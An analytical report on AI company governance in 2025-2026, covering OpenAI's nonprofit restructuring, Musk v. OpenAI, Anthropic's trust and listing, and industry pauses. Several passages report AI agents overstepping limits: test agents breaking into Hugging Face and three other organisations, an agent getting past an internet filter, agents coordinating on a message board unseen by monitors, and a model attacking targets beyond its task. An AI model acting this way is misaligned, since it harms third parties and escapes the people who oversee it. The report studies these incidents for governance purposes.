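Anthropic also limited access to Mythos before the public knew of any harm. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write a working attack for less than $50. Selling it to everyone would have brought in revenue, but Anthropic did not sell a version to the general public until June. It may have given up less revenue than it seems, though. Amodei said in May that demand had grown far faster than Anthropic had planned for, so the company might have struggled to find enough computing power to serve Mythos widely.

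Developers should get no credit for restraint that a government required, and some restrictions that year came from the US government. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and the related, more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 on national security grounds, then lifted the order on 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

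The August pauses followed serious failures. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were meant to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it announced its pauses a month later. The tests went back to April, when Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for public release.

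A purely selfish company would probably have paused too. The damage from these break-ins was far below what either company is worth, so neither was judgment proof in Shavell's sense (unable to pay for the harm it causes), and each could expect to pay for any repetition. The Federal Trade Commission and a US senator opened inquiries into OpenAI. OpenAI's first pause also cost it fairly little, because it kept selling its existing models, restarted the largest training run on 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

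OpenAI gave up more with its decisions in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Nobody reported any damage, but OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

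OpenAI came closest to taking a precaution when it shelved a nearly finished product because of internal test results. The decision also made business sense, since few companies want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Its financial cost is hard to estimate. Lost sales of the shelved model may explain part of OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, but so may competition from Anthropic.

These pauses also bear on the argument for dropping the old pledges. Anthropic had said that pausing on its own would help nobody, and OpenAI had tied its safeguards to what competitors did. Within months both companies had paused some of their work while rivals carried on, and both remained competitive. This shows that a company can withstand a short pause, and that it may pause without a pledge when it is alarmed enough. It does not refute the argument, because these pauses lasted weeks and a pause to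 solve a deep safety problem might last years.

### Outside evaluators and a wider slowdown

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whether or not other developers did. Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

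Such evaluators could fill a gap left by outside testers, who usually saw a model only briefly before its release, and some of whom took payment from the developer. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testers at OpenAI had finished some of their work only after many employees were already using the model. By 2026, some of the worst failures were happening during training and testing, before any release. An evaluator inside the company could see these failures and would also know how staff had responded to earlier warnings.

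The pledge's value depends on its terms. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has reason to soften criticism. One who can publish findings without permission could embarrass the company, and one who could also stop a training run would have real power over it. The pledge gives evaluators access but doesn't let them stop a training run.

The most visible step in the weeks that followed was the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies accepted outside auditors. A day earlier, the UK government's AI Security Institute had given a useful example of what independent testers can do. It published its tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given the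 institute enough access to find this, and the institute published the result even though it was unflattering to the company. However, the institute's staff were testing a model, not watching the company from inside. To check the pledge itself, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see, and what they may publish.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to slow down alone. By June, both had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Hassabis had said he would support one. But all three wanted several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute noted that they had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

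A sincere developer and a self-interested one could both set such a condition, and it requires nothing of them until their competitors agree. Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Later that month, President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

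## What happened to nonprofit control at OpenAI as its value grew?

OpenAI was a charity registered in Delaware when its founders argued over control of it in 2017. The state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The charity's backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. The business beneath the nonprofit has since reached a valuation of $852 billion, and the nonprofit has lost part of its control over it.

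### A company with a ceiling on profit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. The nonprofit's board managed the company, and directors who held a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that the company's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a kind of donation.

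OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The cap would not affect that investor if their share of the profits came to $600 million, but if it came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

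A cap that high limits investors' returns only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few companies have reached. OpenAI's leaders thought AGI might bring that kind of success, and the cap was meant to stop a handful of shareholders from owning most of the gains. But OpenAI could raise the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times in ten years.

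Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit's board could in theory have declined to sell the most powerful system OpenAI ever built.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, used the board's greatest power by dismissing Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do this.

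The directors who dismissed Altman had little support. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering them all jobs, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Some investors explored suing the board. Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

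It is hard to say how far money drove the revolt. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors explained themselves so poorly that a loyal employee with no shares might have signed the letter too. The directors' motives are almost as unclear. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which found that the old board had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

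It is therefore unclear whether profit took priority over the mission that week, but much clearer that the board's power was limited. The directors needed employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep cooperating, and both of these superstakeholders were ready to carry on without the board.

### Equity and silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also had to keep the promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

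Altman said that he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares, though executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

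These terms mattered for nonprofit control because part-time directors rely on staff to tell them what is going wrong. Former employees can speak most freely, but OpenAI had given them a large financial reason to keep quiet.

That same month OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Altman was one of its four original members, so the chief executive would help review his own decisions. He left the committee in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

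### The plan to end nonprofit control

By then investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a conventional for-profit within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a round of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. If the board had refused to restructure, it would have put more than $26 billion at risk.

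In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation to run and control the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder, with a stake the press valued at about $30 billion, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

Some of the opponents were competitors with an interest in slowing OpenAI down. Musk, who had founded xAI by then, sued OpenAI and in February 2025 led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Meta asked California's attorney general to block the plan. Other opponents had less to gain. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

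On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general, who could have taken OpenAI to court. OpenAI's leaders also had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. The Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk. A nonprofit that picks the board protects the current directors and chief executive from a hostile buyer, as well as protecting the mission from investors.

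OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid the rest of its money by the end of the year, even though the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chose the board. The investors evidently cared more about getting ordinary shares without a cap on returns than about removing the nonprofit, so OpenAI's December 2024 plan had offered to give up more control than it needed to in order to get the money.

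### What the attorneys general obtained

*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the organisers of the Not For Private Gain open letter, compares the old structure, the plan and the outcome. The table summarises the main differences.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can veto safety and security decisions |
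| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The attorneys general attached 20 conditions to their agreement not to object. The most unusual requires the directors of the public benefit corporation to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. On most questions they must still balance profit against the mission, as in any such company.

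The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But OpenAI could previously have withdrawn those powers at will, and doing so now would risk legal action from two states, which makes this one of the few binding commitments in the industry.

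The attorneys general also get regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any sale of control or change in the company's mission. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

Parts of the agreement are vaguer than they look. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that describes the committee's powers. The duty to consider only the mission does not clearly extend to other decisions where profit and the public good may conflict, such as lobbying. The promise to help a safer rival is in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI agreed to follow the Charter but left the promise out of the company's certificate of incorporation, so the promise probably isn't legally binding.

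Shareholders also gained the power to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to pass it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. This power is weak, but investors could use it to remove a director they thought too cautious.

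### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit's largest loss was the profit caps, whose value depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps. Suppose they came to $1 trillion for all investors and staff, and the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of profits until everyone reached their cap.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
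|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit gained from the exchange unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. Above that it loses heavily, and OpenAI had created the caps for payouts that large. If the caps had risen by 20% a year for ten years, as The Economist reported they might, the nonprofit would be better off with 26% until profits passed $8 trillion. So OpenAI's earlier decision to let the caps rise may have cost the nonprofit a lot of money before anyone discussed a conversion.

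Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the committee judges whether a model is safe to release.

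The nonprofit also lost its right to decide what happens to AGI. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence. Under the previous deal, OpenAI could end that access by declaring that it had built AGI. Not For Private Gain calls the change "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019 only to pay for AGI that a nonprofit would govern.

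### Is the control real?

Critics of the new structure point out that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Transformer described the others as people who largely defer to Altman. A Foundation director who thinks the company's board has failed must therefore persuade fellow directors to remove themselves from it.

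The directors' outside interests are a second problem. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July 2026 run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that anyone has voted for the wrong reasons, but the company's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent.

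Not For Private Gain was milder than the critics who call the nonprofit's control illusory. It judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgments are reasonable because they use different baselines. Under the December 2024 plan, nobody with a duty to the public could have stopped a release, and now a committee can. But the nonprofit managed the whole business before the recapitalisation, and now it has to work through a separate board on everything except safety and security.

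The Foundation also has little capacity to use the powers it kept. By September 2026 it had hired staff to make grants, but it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help it oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has the final say on whether a model is safe to release.

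The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, one weakness of nonprofit control, has since shrunk. The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, and gave him a seat on the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

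The board probably would not have picked Christiano if it wanted a director who would approve everything. But he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board, and nine of the other directors also sit on the company's board. He has asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and in his statement he does not ask them to trust OpenAI because he has joined it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

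Musk's 2024 lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (a legal duty to use donations for their intended purpose) and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, among other remedies. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI answered that Musk had known about and accepted the move towards profit, and had sued only after he failed to take over.

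On one day of the three-week trial in Oakland, California, three witnesses suggested to the jury that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. They were Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at the company; a director who had voted to dismiss Altman; and an expert on nonprofits. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a recorded deposition that the mission had been "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*.

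Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That is a fair argument for selling shares but a poor one for the December 2024 plan, since SoftBank paid in full while the nonprofit kept control of the board. Musk was an awkward defender of nonprofit control. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reported his testimony that he had first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats.

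On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported her saying that so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

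OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for his claims. Any harm to him had happened before the cut-off dates, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. No court has approved what OpenAI did, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether it had violated its nonprofit structure. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not rule on the claim against Microsoft or on OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct disqualified him.

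Musk promised to appeal, but a party can normally do so only when the whole case is over, and his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still before the same judge. The day after the verdict, he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By autumn 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language review of the case, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. (The xAI appeal some newspapers reported that summer concerns a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.) In July the judge appointed a mediator, so the parties may settle without any court ruling on the nonprofit's mission.

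A donor who thinks a charity is drifting from its mission can run out of time to sue. The change that makes a lawsuit worthwhile may become obvious only when very large sums are involved, but the deadline can start to run years earlier. Musk missed the deadline even though he had the money and motive to sue.

### Has the safety committee used its powers?

The best evidence that the committee has any effect also comes from the trial. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted.

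If the account is accurate, OpenAI gave an outside body real power and obeyed when that body used it, as we would expect from a developer that sincerely puts its mission first. But Kolter didn't say which models were delayed or for how long. A three-day delay to finish a test would cost almost nothing, whereas a three-month delay could cost billions of dollars. OpenAI could publish these details without revealing anything useful to rivals.

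The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of OpenAI's governance. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but said there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain found that the agents crashed a server on 4 July, and that OpenAI repaired it and resumed its tests three days later. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

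Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about any of these warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee may review how the company develops models as well as how it releases them, so the tests were within its remit. But its clearest power is to halt a release, which doesn't help if a model does damage before anyone proposes releasing it. A few part-time directors could supervise testing only if employees alerted them in time, and OpenAI has meanwhile split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that this puts the specialists closer to the engineers, which may make their warnings more useful, but the committee may no longer have one group it can ask about those risks.

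OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn are weak evidence for the committee's influence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company attributed the August pause partly to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development when a model reached "Critical" risk. OpenAI had judged that Astra might be able to carry out hacking at that level. The company deserves some credit for keeping a promise it made before it knew what it would have to give up.

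OpenAI kept the rest of the promise less well. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed, but OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it every year. It therefore worked out the safeguards for Astra while the model was in development. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, so the committee must have either approved the release or chosen not to stop it, and the committee's reasons are not public.

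When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither account mentions the committee. The committee may have worked behind the scenes, or the possibility of a veto may have made managers more careful. The company might also have made the same decision without it.

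So far, the public knows of two delays that the committee requested and the company accepted, and of no disagreements between them. The stock market listing that OpenAI plans for 2027 will make disagreements more expensive. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board and the committee's veto will survive the listing. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the company's charter that would weaken its special shares, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would vote on that approval also sit on the company's board.

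## Can a trust or foundation overrule founders and investors?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are responsible for protecting the company's mission but, unlike their counterparts at OpenAI, do not sit on its board. Their main power is to choose and dismiss most of the directors. Whether they could use that power against the founders depends on rules that Anthropic has rewritten since it created the trust.

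### The trust before the listing

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. That aim, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Five trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A special class of stock, Class T, would let them choose one of five directors at first and a majority within about four years.

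Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not announce the percentages. It called this a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment that might go wrong, and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

The trust was slow to use its powers. Two of the original trustees left within eight months, including Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in 2024, but its appointees did not hold four of the seven seats until April 2026. Kreps resigned the next month, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post that pieces the rules together from the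 company's certificate of incorporation. Kreps's departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. So when Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over how to respond.

### What the listing changed

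The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus included no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The table compares the rules at three dates.

| | Design of 2023 | October 2026, before the listing | After the listing |
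|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | One of five, rising to a majority | Four of seven, one of them vacant | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Holders of common stock, and investors | Two for holders of common stock, one for investors | Three, elected by Class F and Class A |
| Founders' general votes | From their own shares | From their own shares | 50.1%, plus their own shares |
| Who can overrule the trust | A supermajority of shareholders | Presumably the same | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

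Founder LLC, a company the founders set up, holds the Class F share. Each founder has one vote in the company, so any four of the seven can normally direct the share. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, who include the public. The chief executive therefore does not control the share alone, but the number of people needed to control it falls as founders leave. If only three remained, two could direct more than half of the general vote.

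A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, about 18 months after the shortfall began, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But the share has no expiry date, so founders who stay could keep it for decades.

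Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic gives out almost entirely in proportion to the stock that employees have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most votes. A higher price for the pledged stock would benefit the causes they support but not them personally. These employees also work for the founders.

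If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved control of the failsafe from investors to insiders. Before, the danger was that investors would combine against the trust, or that someone would buy enough shares to dissolve it and then run the company for profit. That is now much harder. But the founders, whom the trustees would most likely need to restrain, are now one of the two groups that can together overrule the trustees.

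Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the whole structure "novel", although parts of it are familiar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares it to three earlier arrangements, including the one at the New York Times. The family that controls the newspaper elects about 70% of its directors through a special class of share and, unlike Anthropic's trustees, also collects dividends.

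Although the trust exists to provide independent oversight, it has had the side effect of making it easier for Anthropic to give a founder a post normally closed to insiders. Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one that requires independent directors to choose board nominees. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that chooses them.

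### Trustees against founders

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion a month. The trustees want three more months of testing, which would cost $6 billion in sales, but all seven founders want to launch now.

The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. The prospectus also gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can advise the company and try to persuade the four directors they chose. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

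If all four directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three and tell management to wait. But directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees, and must weigh profit as well as the mission. One of the four might honestly conclude that the model is safe enough and side with the founders' three, in which case the board would vote four to three to launch.

The trustees can then remove the director who disagreed with them. That alone would leave the board tied, and a motion to delay normally fails on a tie. They would also need a replacement who shared their view and was ready to serve. Finding one could take weeks, and Anthropic might release the model in the meantime. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is unclear whether an ordinary product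 launch would count.

Suppose the trustees act in time and the board orders the delay. The founders' 50.1% would not help them directly, because shareholders do not vote on product launches and the Class F share cannot remove directors the trust elected. The board could replace a chief executive who refused to obey. The founders' remaining legal option would be to ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Public shareholders could sell their shares or complain, but they could not decide the matter.

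The founders could also threaten to resign. If five of them left for good, the Class F share would start to expire and the trust would keep its majority, so the founders would lose their legal control. The threat might still work, because the trustees would be left in charge of a company that had lost its leaders and perhaps many of its engineers. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but gave in to the same kind of threat.

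So the trustees are strongest when the founders disagree with one another or the staff side with the trust. The listing has also made it harder to keep a serious dispute quiet. American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days, so the public would soon learn that the trust had removed someone, though not always why.

### Powerless, or untested?

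In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, published a post called "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". He argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had real power, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how many shareholders it took to override the trustees. If the threshold was low, a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust whenever they disagreed with it. The trust had also been slow to fill vacancies and choose directors, so outsiders had few actions to judge it by.

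Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME at about the same time that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority, which answered the most worrying version of the criticism. The certificate of incorporation later showed the thresholds. Stein-Perlman tentatively judged them reasonable, but he still could not tell who held enough votes to meet them.

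He also noticed a clause that let the company, and some groups of long-standing shareholders, enforce the trust. The clause may be innocent, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue a careless trustee, so somebody else needs the right to do it. But investors might also use it to harass trustees who cost them money, and outsiders would have to read the trust agreement to judge which was more likely. According to loops, Anthropic had still not published that agreement in early October 2026. loops also found references to an unpublished voting agreement that might limit how the trust picks directors.

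The trust's defenders have a good argument for the failsafe. The trustees choose their own successors, and they can become foolish or complacent like any other group. Without a way to correct them, the company would rely permanently on the judgement of five people to oversee a technology it considers dangerous. But the people best placed to use the failsafe are seldom neutral about whether the trustees have gone wrong. Those people were investors in 2023, and now they seem to be the founders and their staff.

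The only well-documented evidence of the trustees' influence is the list of directors they chose, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Outsiders can mostly only guess at what else the trustees have achieved. Anthropic's board was supposed to consult them before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the public does not know what they advised when it dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites the limits on its Mythos model and its decision not to make image and video generators as examples of restraint, but this does not show that the trustees had anything to do with either. Kolter has testified in court that his committee at OpenAI delayed two models, but no Anthropic trustee seems to have described a similar case.

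Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. People like these know how large institutions fail, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic. But in the dispute over the delayed model, they would have to decide whether the tests were good enough based mostly on evidence from people who worked for the founders.

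### The ice cream precedent

Most critics of mission guardians fear that they will do too little because they will give way to investors, founders and staff. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians may also do too much. In their view, guardians who choose themselves answer to nobody, and no company can reward them for doing their job well because benefiting society is too vague a goal to measure. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which the paper calls "double trouble".

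The first example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever ran the operations and finances. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

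In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that the Israeli partner's licence would not be renewed. The directors held that selling the ice cream in Israel conflicted with the social mission. The announcement led to boycotts of Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Lawsuits followed, including three between Unilever and the directors. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's permanently. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that the directors ended up making permanent the sales they had tried to stop. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

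The paper's second example is OpenAI, whose directors put the company at risk of collapse by dismissing Altman. He returned in a stronger position, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors. Anthropic, the third example, has avoided such a crisis. Fried and Reiter suggest that this may be because of its failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". The failsafe limits the damage that trustees can do to investors, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

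The paper appeared in May 2026, before the prospectus, and describes a switch that a supermajority of investors could use. If the founders and employees now hold that switch, it protects outside investors only when the insiders agree with them. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

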